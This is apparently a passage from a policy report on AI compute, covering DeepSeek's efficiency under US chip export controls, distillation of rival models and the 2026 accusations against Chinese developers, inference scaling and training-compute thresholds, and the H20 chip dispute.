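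Both sides agreed that efficiency would keep improving but disagreed about who would benefit. The Brookings commentary warned that China would eventually make its own advanced chips and would then have plenty of compute as well as efficient methods. Heim and Huang responded by pointing to the performance effect, since companies with far more chips could also use DeepSeek's published methods. They wrote that they were glad DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,000 H800s instead of 200,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

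Heim and Huang also questioned whether a single model is a fair test of export controls. Two thousand chips are easy to find in a country that has several hundred thousand, so controls can seldom prevent one particular training run. They have more effect after training. Heim and Huang estimated that AI companies use 60% to 80% of their compute to run models for customers, and companies also need compute to generate training data for the next model. A shortage makes both slower and more expensive. V3 and R1 provide little evidence of this effect, because a technical paper describes how a company trained a model and includes little about how many customers it had to turn away. Heim and Huang expected controls to delay the spread of AI, not stop it, and thought governments should use that time to prepare.

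### What scarcity can take credit for

The workarounds for the H800's slow NVLink connections are the strongest examples of the induced innovation Hicks described. DeepSeek's engineers say they avoided tensor parallelism because of the H800. The slow connections also gave them more reason to work on DualPipe and on the programs that move data between chips. These methods keep the chips from waiting but do not reduce the number of operations a model needs, so most of their benefit was to recover speed that the H800 would otherwise have lost. A developer with H100s would have had less speed to recover.

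The small number of chips may have had a larger effect than the weakness of each one. Training a dense model of Llama's size on the same text, with the same 2,048 chips running at the same speed, would have taken DeepSeek about 530 days. No company would wait that long for a model that rivals would overtake before it was finished, so DeepSeek had to choose between a much smaller dense model and a mixture of experts. Meta had enough chips to train a large dense model and did so. Scarcity therefore plausibly influenced DeepSeek's choice of a mixture of experts, the decision that saved the most compute, although DeepSeek was adopting and refining a known design.

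A lack of money could have led to the same choice. Zhao and colleagues present their methods as a way for smaller teams to compete with companies whose clusters they could never afford. Liang's remark about funding suggests that chips were the tighter limit for DeepSeek, but it is the only evidence on that point, and mixture of experts would have appealed to a small company in any country.

DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention and group relative policy optimisation. Both save resources that a company short of chips would value highly, but everyone else would value them too, so the savings are weak evidence that scarcity led to the inventions. Zhao and colleagues list several other ways to reduce the memory that attention needs, which other researchers developed without a chip shortage. The case for crediting scarcity with 8-bit training and multi-token prediction is even weaker,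 because DeepSeek was building on work by others.

DeepSeek's record therefore gives some support to the first premise of the argument from scarcity, that shortage leads developers to find savings they would otherwise have missed. The controls demonstrably caused some engineering work, and they probably pushed DeepSeek towards a sparse model sooner or more firmly than it would have gone by itself. The savings traced directly to the controls came from hiding communication behind computation, which could cut the time needed on a handicapped chip by at most about half. The larger savings came from methods that developers with plenty of chips were also pursuing.

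## Distillation from stronger models

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one, is another way to save compute. DeepSeek published six small models trained on the outputs of its R1 model, and American companies accuse it of training on their models' outputs. A developer's training figures for a distilled model leave out the compute that went into the better model.

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. Today developers usually prompt the teacher for training data, which is how the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) described distillation to the US Senate, but the original method was different.

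### Matching probabilities and copying answers

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google made the original form widely known in 2015. In this form, the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

T is a setting called temperature, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly. If the teacher gives three candidate words probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 at a temperature of 1, these become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07 at a temperature of 2. Training then adjusts the student's probabilities, q_i, to minimise −Σ p_i log q_i. The student learns more from each token than it would from ordinary text, which shows only the word that came next and not how likely the alternatives were. However, the student's developer needs the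 teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model generally do not reveal in full.

The other form uses only the teacher's written answers, which the student trains on like any other text. Anyone who can query the teacher can collect them. DeepSeek made its six small models this way, and the American accusations against Chinese developers also concern written output. A teacher can also help without writing the answers, for instance by removing errors from training data or grading the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

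Synthetic data is a broader term than distillation and covers any training text written by a model, including text for its own further training. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which may come from a teacher model or from people. Neither term implies that a stronger model passed on its abilities. In independent discovery, a model gains abilities without a teacher, as R1-Zero did through reinforcement learning.

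### What the student is spared

Learning by trial and error takes a weak model a lot of compute. Suppose a small model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and a large one solves it half the time. The small model needs 1,000 attempts on average to find a correct solution, and the large one needs two. If the small model makes 16 attempts per problem, as R1-Zero did, about 98% of these groups of 16 will contain no correct answer, and it will learn nothing from them. But it can learn straight away from a solution written by the large model, whose developer has already run the search that made such solutions easy to produce.

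DeepSeek trained its six student models on the same 800,000 examples it had used for R1. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, cites Epoch AI's estimate that these examples contained 6.4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on them for two or three passes takes roughly 2.5 to 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used in V3's main training run.

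Distillation added reasoning to existing capable models with little compute, but that excludes the compute used to train those models in the first place. DeepSeek built its 32-billion-parameter distilled model on one from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Alibaba reported training that family on up to 18 trillion tokens, which would mean about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for this model, as much as DeepSeek-V3.

### The models distilled from R1

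The *DeepSeek-R1* paper gives percentage scores for all six students and for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher.

| Model | Parameters, in billions | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Graduate-level science | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled Llama | 70 | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
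| Distilled Qwen | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Llama | 8 | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen with reinforcement learning only | 32 | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The most informative comparison is with the model in the last row, which DeepSeek trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It scored 25.6 points lower on the AIME than the distilled model of the same size, and 17 points lower on the programming test. Even the 7-billion-parameter distilled model beat it on the AIME. Guo and colleagues concluded that distillation is the more economical way to make a small model reason, but that going beyond present limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

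The experiment does not show that small models need a teacher, because DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run may have stopped too early or used a less effective method. In March 2025 Alibaba reported an AIME score of 79.5% for QwQ-32B, a model of the same size that it had trained with much more reinforcement learning. The two approaches also combine well, since distillation gives reinforcement learning a much better starting point. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to its distilled models.

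### Ability on unfamiliar tasks

A student could learn to solve the kinds of problem its teacher demonstrated and remain weak at everything else. The smallest R1 student partly fits this pattern. It scored three times as high on the AIME as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 9.3%. On graduate-level science questions, where guessing gives 25%, it scored 33.8% and GPT-4o scored 49.9%. It kept 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only about a quarter of R1's score on LiveCodeBench. The 32-billion-parameter student kept 87% to 97% of R1's score on each of the four tests. Larger students evidently retain more, perhaps because they already have the knowledge needed to use the reasoning they learn from the teacher. But all four tests cover subjects close to the training examples, so they reveal little about how the students perform on other subjects.

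Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports company research finding that distillation can help a student gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects. Anthropic, whose Claude models serve as teachers, gave no scores for this finding and has a commercial interest in stopping distillation.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an experiment in which two copies of the same student model learned from a teacher's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning. The other saw the final answers, reasoning summaries and use of software tools that a customer would see. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better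 at first. After further training, it stayed ahead only with the largest amount of compute tested, and the other copy did better with less. The experiment compares two students that both had a teacher, so it cannot show how much of the teacher's ability either one lost.

Comparing finished American and Chinese models does not settle the matter either. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. This could be because distillation passes on mainly the skills that a developer asks about, or because Chinese developers concentrate on commercially useful skills. Separating the two explanations would require training the same large model with and without distilled data, which CNAS says would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Published evidence supports some transfer to related tasks but gives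 no general figure for how much.

### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish ordinary distillation from the unauthorised kind. American developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and OpenAI offers customers tools for doing so. In a February 2026 memo to Congress, OpenAI accepted that distillation has legitimate uses but said it does not let anyone use its outputs "to create imitation frontier AI models", according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. Computer Weekly reports that OpenAI also used the memo to accuse DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American capabilities.

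Later that month Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. In September it accused seven developers and gave much larger numbers for some of them.

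| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
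| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | none |
| SenseTime | not named | no figure | none |

Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, shown them Claude's replies and kept exchanges as training data. It expressed high confidence in its attributions. In February, it based them on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence.

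The number of exchanges is only a rough guide to how much a student learned. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the first 16 million exchanges held 150 to 400 billion tokens. It argues that even a third of this would exceed R1's 6.4 billion tokens of examples "by orders of magnitude". A third would be about 8 to 21 times R1's total, and the companies' shares were far from equal. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges, which would be 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens if they were of average length, less than R1's set. On the same assumption, Alibaba's later total would be 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens, equal to a tenth to a quarter of V3's training text, though Anthropic did not say how much of the material Alibaba used.

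On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and found related activity in a cluster of more than 15,000. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot but could not tell whether a single actor was behind the whole campaign. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI gave no success rate.

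### The dispute over Kimi K3

The most specific public accusation concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that he also accused the company of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips.

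Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation, according to the American broadcaster VOA. Researchers also objected that nobody had produced evidence for the accusation, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the wider American allegations on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said that the claims lacked a factual and legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique.

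Users had noticed that K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* cites an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt that found this in a significant share of K3's answers. This suggests that K3's training text included Claude's writing, but it doesn't show how the writing got there. Claude's answers are widely available online, so a developer can collect them without querying Claude. DeepSeek gave a similar explanation in a revised version of the R1 paper, writing that V3's web data contained many answers by OpenAI's models but that the company had not deliberately added any in the last phase of pre-training.

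The companies' later disclosures strengthen the general case against Moonshot more than the specific claim about K3. The surge that OpenAI reported came eight days after K3's release, too late to have contributed to it. Anthropic's figure of 23 million exchanges covers May to July, so some of those may also have come too late. Anthropic also says that Moonshot sent its requests mostly to Opus models, and that the attempt to distill Fable was by Z.ai, which gave up and turned to other models. But if Anthropic is right, Moonshot was already collecting Claude's answers before February, and K3 could have benefited from those. Better architecture and distillation could both have contributed to K3, since the first makes pre-training more efficient and the second mostly helps post-training.

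### Countermeasures

American developers have responded by showing customers less of their models' reasoning, watching for coordinated requests, checking identities and closing accounts. They also share warnings with one another and with cloud providers. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes restrictions on customers' reuse of a record of Claude's reasoning in a later request. The restrictions applied only to new accounts at first, but they apply to everyone who uses Anthropic's newest models. Some honest customers have had to change their software as a result.

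In OpenAI's own tests, automated attackers recovered the hidden reasoning from an earlier request 54% of the time with the original safeguards and 0.2% of the time with a newer model and safeguards. But customers still need to see the answers, and OpenAI's experiment with two students suggests that a student can learn a good deal from answers and summaries alone. Closing accounts also has limits. Anthropic says that when it shut down one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another group. Many customers also reach American models through cloud companies, and CNAS notes that these companies' privacy commitments may keep the developer from seeing what customers ask.

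### What a student's training compute leaves out

A training-compute threshold can miss a distilled model because most of the compute behind its abilities went into training the teacher. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a student on the answers of a teacher that took 10^26 FLOP. The student's own training compute is half the European threshold, although it may share abilities with a model trained with ten times the threshold.

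The preamble to the European Union's AI Act says that the total should include computation used for "synthetic data generation". On its face, this covers the operations the teacher uses to write answers, but it does not mention the far larger number used to train the teacher. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a teacher with ten times V3's active parameters could write 400 billion tokens with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding this would raise the total for the student in the example to only 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier models counts the original training run and the developer's later changes to the model, so it also leaves out the training of a separate teacher.

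Counting all of the teacher's compute would go too far the other way. A hobbyist who fine-tuned a tiny model on a few thousand answers from a leading model would then exceed every threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, which was later amended, took a middle course. It covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. This avoided adding up FLOP across companies, but a regulator would still have to know which teacher a developer had used, and a developer that had collected answers secretly would have a strong reason to hide it.

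Chip controls have a similar gap. They limit the hardware a company can buy or rent, but not the answers it can collect from models running on other people's hardware. CNAS argues that distillation therefore saves Chinese developers' own compute. Anthropic nevertheless maintains that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. This is doubtful for the distillation step itself. Training a model of V3's size on 400 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 3% of V3's main run. Anthropic's argument is stronger for training the base model and for any reinforcement learning that follows distillation, since both still require a lot of compute. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly told VOA that measures against distillation would affect updates to existing models sooner, while limits on remote computing would affect the large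 pre-training runs behind new flagship models.

Distillation requires access to a teacher model, so governments and companies can also limit it by controlling that access. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it did not offer to the general public. Once a model is released, however, distillation attempts can begin quickly. When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours. A successful student can also become a teacher for other models, as R1 did for its six students. If the developer publishes that teacher's weights, nobody can withdraw access to it.

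Distillation therefore helps developers catch up much more than it helps them lead. A student model can overtake its teacher through further reinforcement learning or by combining what it learns from several teachers, but its developer then needs compute to make new discoveries. As a result, estimates of catch-up progress overstate how fast followers would advance if they lost access to stronger models. US policymakers have begun to treat this access as a separate problem from chips. In a memorandum of April 2026, the White House promised to help American companies defend themselves against unauthorised distillation. A bill then before Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would direct the government to identify and punish those who carry it out.

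### Scarcity as a motive

CNAS presents distillation as one way Chinese developers try to overcome their shortage of computing power. The shortage does give them an incentive, since a company with few chips gains more from avoiding a long search. But distillation would help almost any developer behind the frontier, and it is attractive even to those at the front. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used it for its open model Olmo 3, and the German company Black Forest Labs used it to make smaller versions of its own image generator. CNAS says Chinese developers may also turn to distillation because China has fewer firms that sell expert-written training data.

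The largest distillation campaign that Anthropic reported came from Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business and is unlikely to be the Chinese developer with the fewest chips. This does not suggest that distillation rises with chip scarcity, but the evidence is weak because large companies do more of most things. No published study compares how much developers distil when they are equally far behind the frontier but have different chip supplies.

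A commentary in Just Security concludes from the disclosures of February 2026 that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. This is plausible for the skills a model acquires in post-training. Distillation cannot explain the efficiency of V3's design, because copying a rival's answers does not reduce the computation needed to run a mixture of experts or let a chip calculate with 8-bit numbers. It therefore weakens the claim that scarcity made Chinese developers inventive, but only for the part of their progress that came from other companies' models. Nobody outside the Chinese developers knows how large that part is.

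## Using more compute when the model runs

A developer with too little compute for a large training run can also spend more compute each time it uses the finished model. OpenAI drew wide attention to this possibility in September 2024 with its reasoning model o1. It published a chart showing that o1's scores on the AIME, a school mathematics competition, rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more compute spent on each question. Training-compute thresholds count the compute used for reinforcement learning but not the compute used to answer questions.

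### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and agents

The simplest method is to let the model write out its reasoning before it answers, so that it can split a problem into steps and catch some of its own mistakes. Ten times as much reasoning takes at least ten times the compute. Models have to learn to use the extra length. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that more inference did little for earlier models and that reinforcement learning changed this. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) cites an estimate that reasoning models did as well on three tests of science and mathematics as ordinary models of similar scale would have with ten times the training compute.

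A developer can also run the model many times on the same problem and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one correct answer, and 500 give more than 99%. If each has a 0.01% chance, 100 attempts give only 1%. Someone also has to pick out the correct answer. A computer can do this with little compute for a program with automatic tests or a formal proof, but an essay or a business plan needs a judge, who may be wrong. Using a simplified mathematical model of this selection step, *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that extra attempts are a better use of compute than extra training if the judge is good and the task is fairly easy. The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

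A model can also build on its earlier attempts. In recursive self-aggregation, it repeatedly combines several of its answers into better ones. Goemans and colleagues report that this method let a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters match o3-mini at its high setting, although o3-mini is a much stronger OpenAI reasoning model.

An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. The model outputs a command, such as a web search or code to run, a program executes it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to generate its next step. The loop can run for hours and use millions of tokens. Google's Big Sleep, which gives a model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw, according to Goemans and colleagues.

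### How much training compute inference can replace

In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) measured how far a developer can trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse, while keeping performance the same. The table gives the widest range they found for each technique. Each range runs from the least training compute and the most inference compute to the most training compute and the least inference compute.

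| Technique | Range of training compute | Range of inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Many attempts, answers cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| Many attempts, answers costly to check | 10-fold | 28-fold |
| Searching ahead in a board game | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Removing unneeded weights after training | about 10-fold | about 10-fold |
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16-fold | 5-fold |

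For most language tasks, they expected that cutting training compute tenfold would require 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. Only programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, offered the thousandfold saving in the first row. Combining techniques might save a factor of 100 to 1,000, but usually less than the product of the separate savings. The study predates o1 and gave no figure for longer reasoning.

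A developer that expects to use many attempts may also want to train a smaller model on more text. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) set one compute budget for training and another for inference. The compute needed for an attempt is proportional to the model's size, so a model a tenth of the size can make ten attempts with the compute the larger model uses for one. They fitted formulas to 106 models and found that the best model was far smaller than Chinchilla scaling recommends and trained on far more text than its usual 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained models of this kind, which did better than the Chinchilla ones at equal inference budgets.

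The models all had fewer than a billion parameters and were tested on eight easy tasks, so the result may not hold for leading models. If it does, two models with the same training compute could differ considerably in how much they gain from extra inference, and a threshold based on training compute would not distinguish between them.

### One use and a million uses

Which model uses less compute overall depends on how often people use it. Suppose a large model takes 10^25 FLOP to train and 10^18 FLOP to do one long task, about what a model with V3's active parameters needs to write 14 million tokens. A small model takes a tenth of the training compute but, as in the table's second row, 28 times the inference compute to do the task equally well.

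| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| One task | 10^18 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP |
| Total if used once | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Total if used a million times | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP |

For a single task, the small model needs a tenth as much compute as the large one, because inference hardly adds to the total. For a million tasks, it needs 2.6 times as much. The totals are equal at about 330,000 tasks, or about 3.3 billion if each task is a short answer of some 1,350 tokens. Even 3.3 billion answers is not many for a popular service. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that his company generated about 100 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 3.3 billion short answers would take about six weeks.

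Epoch AI also calculated how to divide compute between training and inference to minimize the total. If cutting training compute by a factor of 10^b requires increasing inference compute by a factor of 10^a, the total is lowest when training receives the share a / (a + b), which is 59% at the exchange rate in this example. A company with many customers therefore has good reason to train more and use less compute per answer. Villalobos and Atkinson concluded that the same company could run a much more capable version for its own staff or a few customers by giving each task far more compute than it could give everyone.

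### Ord's argument

In February 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord considered what this might mean for governance in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published by Forethought. He started from reports that training models much larger than GPT-4 was bringing only modest gains, perhaps because good text was running out. If so, developers would put their additional compute into inference. As a rule of thumb, he treated a tenfold increase in inference compute as equivalent to roughly a fivefold increase in pre-training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with about 10^27 FLOP, well above both the European threshold and the American one of 10^26.

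The argument does not need the claim that pre-training has stalled, because a model below a threshold can gain from extra inference whether or not other developers keep training larger ones. It depends much more on the rule of thumb holding over a factor of 10,000. Villalobos and Atkinson found that developers could cut training compute a thousandfold only for tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that doing so took up to a million times as much inference compute. Ord acknowledged that many methods stop helping well before that. He cited OpenAI's o3, which had used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, as a sign of fast progress. But these are different models, so the comparison does not show that a single model kept improving over the whole range.

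Ord's first version said that inference threatened to break the whole approach of training-compute thresholds. In the revised report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025), he wrote that inference complicates the thresholds but that regulators need not abandon them, since the most capable models will probably still have taken a lot of training compute. He suggested that regulators test models with generous inference budgets, or add a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, raised the corresponding legal problem. The EU AI Act counts the "cumulative compute" used for training, and a court would have to read that phrase very broadly to cover inference. However, the European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities.

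The effects of extra inference depend largely on whether developers use it for customers or inside the training process. If they use it for customers, a new model has less impact when it is released. A model that needs a hundred times the inference for each task can do only 1% as many tasks on the same chips. Stolen or openly published weights are also worth less, because whoever runs them still has to pay for the inference. These limits help less if the danger lies in a handful of tasks, such as working out how to obtain a biological weapon. Anyone can afford a large multiple of inference for a few questions, so more models can reach a dangerous capability.

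Developers can use the extra inference in training by having a model spend more compute on problems and training the next model on the results. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Its network suggested moves, and a search program used the network thousands of times to look further ahead and find better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to choose those better moves directly and repeated the process. The finished system had a rating of 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s, so the network alone had learned to play at a professional level.

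Ord was unsure whether the process would work for language models, because it might stall after a few rounds or succeed only in subjects with checkable answers. As of October 2025, he had not seen any laboratory use it successfully. In principle, thresholds cover this case better, because the European total includes inference during training. But the duties begin only when the developer puts the model on the European market, so a company could have a much stronger model in-house without outsiders knowing.

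### Gains from outside the model

Goemans and colleagues extend the argument beyond inference. They write that most AI rules assume training determines what a model can do, so its developer can find the dangers by testing before release. They call any improvement from a source other than training a non-model gain and describe three kinds. Inference gain comes from extra compute at the time of use. Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, instructions and groups of cooperating agents. Asset gain comes from things the developer does not have, such as a government's classified data or specialised equipment.

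For inference, the paper cites DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. For systems, it cites Big Sleep and a Chinese state-backed group that built a complex hacking system around Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025. Once someone works out how to build such a system, the method can spread freely. Asset gain is the hardest to assess because the assets are secret, though the paper cites research in which specialised data was worth as much as 1,000 times more training compute.

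The model arguably still sets the limit, since the most impressive agents ran on leading or nearly leading models. Goemans and colleagues accept this but argue that the number of people who can reach a given dangerous capability grows even if the upper limit stays where it is. This is the access effect, caused here by people who never trained a model. Goemans and colleagues want regulators to keep testing models and also to monitor the systems, companies and cloud services that use them. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which under this approach would share responsibility with the businesses that build on its models. Their employer does not affect whether the argument is sound. However, the paper does not estimate how large non-model gains are overall.

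### What test results show about thresholds

Ruiloba Portilla tried to measure the part of the problem that comes from inference. He wrote his study during a fellowship at MIRI, which has proposed an international cap on training compute. He collected published results on four tests and grouped them by the number of tokens the model wrote and by its estimated training compute. In every half-year for which he had data, the average score of the best ten models rose with the number of tokens, then levelled off. Newer models scored higher and levelled off at a higher number of tokens. At any given number of tokens, models with more training compute did better.

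Ruiloba Portilla also estimated how much extra inference can make up for less training. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, models trained with around 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25-fold, but these figures are only 14-fold apart. The difference in operations is probably smaller still. If the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, the smaller model needs about a third of the operations per token, so 14 times the tokens means only about five times the compute. Substituting inference for training would then take less compute on this test than the study suggests.

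The exchange rate also varies by task. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b together, and the larger model took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents, the smaller model gained more. Each of these rates comes from only two settings per model. Across all the tests, the larger model tended to have the advantage on the harder ones, which is reassuring for thresholds if dangerous tasks are also hard.

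Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thresholds remain useful but should allow for the extra capability that inference can add. He considers Ord's concern about customers' use weaker than before, but thinks the one about inference in training is still open. Models are becoming smaller relative to the Chinchilla recommendation, by a factor of 0.58 a year, and the price of running a standard set of tests has fallen by a median of 73-fold a year. Both trends make training examples cheaper to produce. Another way of averaging the price data gives 27-fold without one unusual group and 32,000-fold with it, so the rate is very uncertain. The price data also don't show whether any company is repeating AlphaGo Zero's process with language models.

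The levelling off is weaker evidence than it looks because the curves join different models at different numbers of tokens, so they do not show what would happen if one model used more tokens. The study also leaves out repeated attempts with selection, the method with by far the widest range in Villalobos and Atkinson's table. It therefore counts against the idea that longer reasoning alone can make a threshold ineffective, but it does not rule out large gains on tasks where answers are easy to check, which may include finding flaws in software.

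### The H20 chip

Heavy inference makes thresholds less reliable, but it also makes chips more valuable, and the American dispute over Nvidia's H20 was largely about this second effect. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with tightened American limits on processing power. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the H200's processing power at more than six times the H20's. But the H20 has a lot of fast memory, which is useful for inference. To write a token, a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory and then does fairly little arithmetic with them. In training, it processes many tokens each time it reads the weights, so arithmetic matters more.

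The H20 is therefore slow at training but good at inference. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* put it more than 20% ahead of the H100 at inference, a chip Nvidia could not sell to China. SemiAnalysis published that figure before mass production began, so it probably came from specifications. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* gives a 20% advantage in peak speed and a 25% shorter wait between tokens when few requests share the chip. With many requests at once, arithmetic speed matters more, so the advantage should shrink.

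In spring 2025 the think tank IFP warned in *The H20 Problem* that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20 chips for $16 billion, enough to more than double China's stock. IFP proposed that export rules also limit memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory. The US government restricted the H20 that April, leading Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge, but by July the government had assured the company that it would license sales again, according to RCR Wireless' *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China* (2025). By August Nvidia was selling the chip with a 15% export fee, according to Miller, Heim and Schneider (2025).

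Leicht objected to the ban in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*. He argued that a country that can buy only H20s still lacks the chips to build a competitive leading model, so the H20 is for deployment rather than development. He added that a ban would lead China to believe the United States now wanted to hold back Chinese growth in general. The distinction between deployment and development holds fairly well for pre-training but is weaker for synthetic data and for reinforcement learning, which, as with R1, depends on generating answers quickly.

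In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the same generation as the H20 and H200. In November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, because Beijing also restricts imports to favour domestic chips.

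Ord expects inference to make both export controls and data-centre monitoring less effective, since developers can spread it over many smaller sites and suppliers. His argument is stronger for monitoring, which works best when the important computation happens in a few huge buildings. Export controls limit the total number of chips, which does not increase when developers spread them over more sites. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access also counts capacity across linked data centres. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it covers access used to supply models as well as to train them. However, the rule sets its limit in units of processing performance, which ignore the memory bandwidth that made the H20 valuable.

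Cloud companies could try to detect misuse by looking for surges in one customer's inference. But Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse would stand out from ordinary heavy use, and reading customers' requests raises serious privacy problems.

### Whether a developer short of chips can use this route

Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips. Each performs 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second in training, as in V3's run, and an assumed 10^14 in inference. The developer could train the small model from the earlier example in about five weeks and the large one in eleven months. A single long task on the small model would take all 1,000 chips less than five minutes. A million such tasks would take nearly nine years on the small model, compared with four months on the large one.

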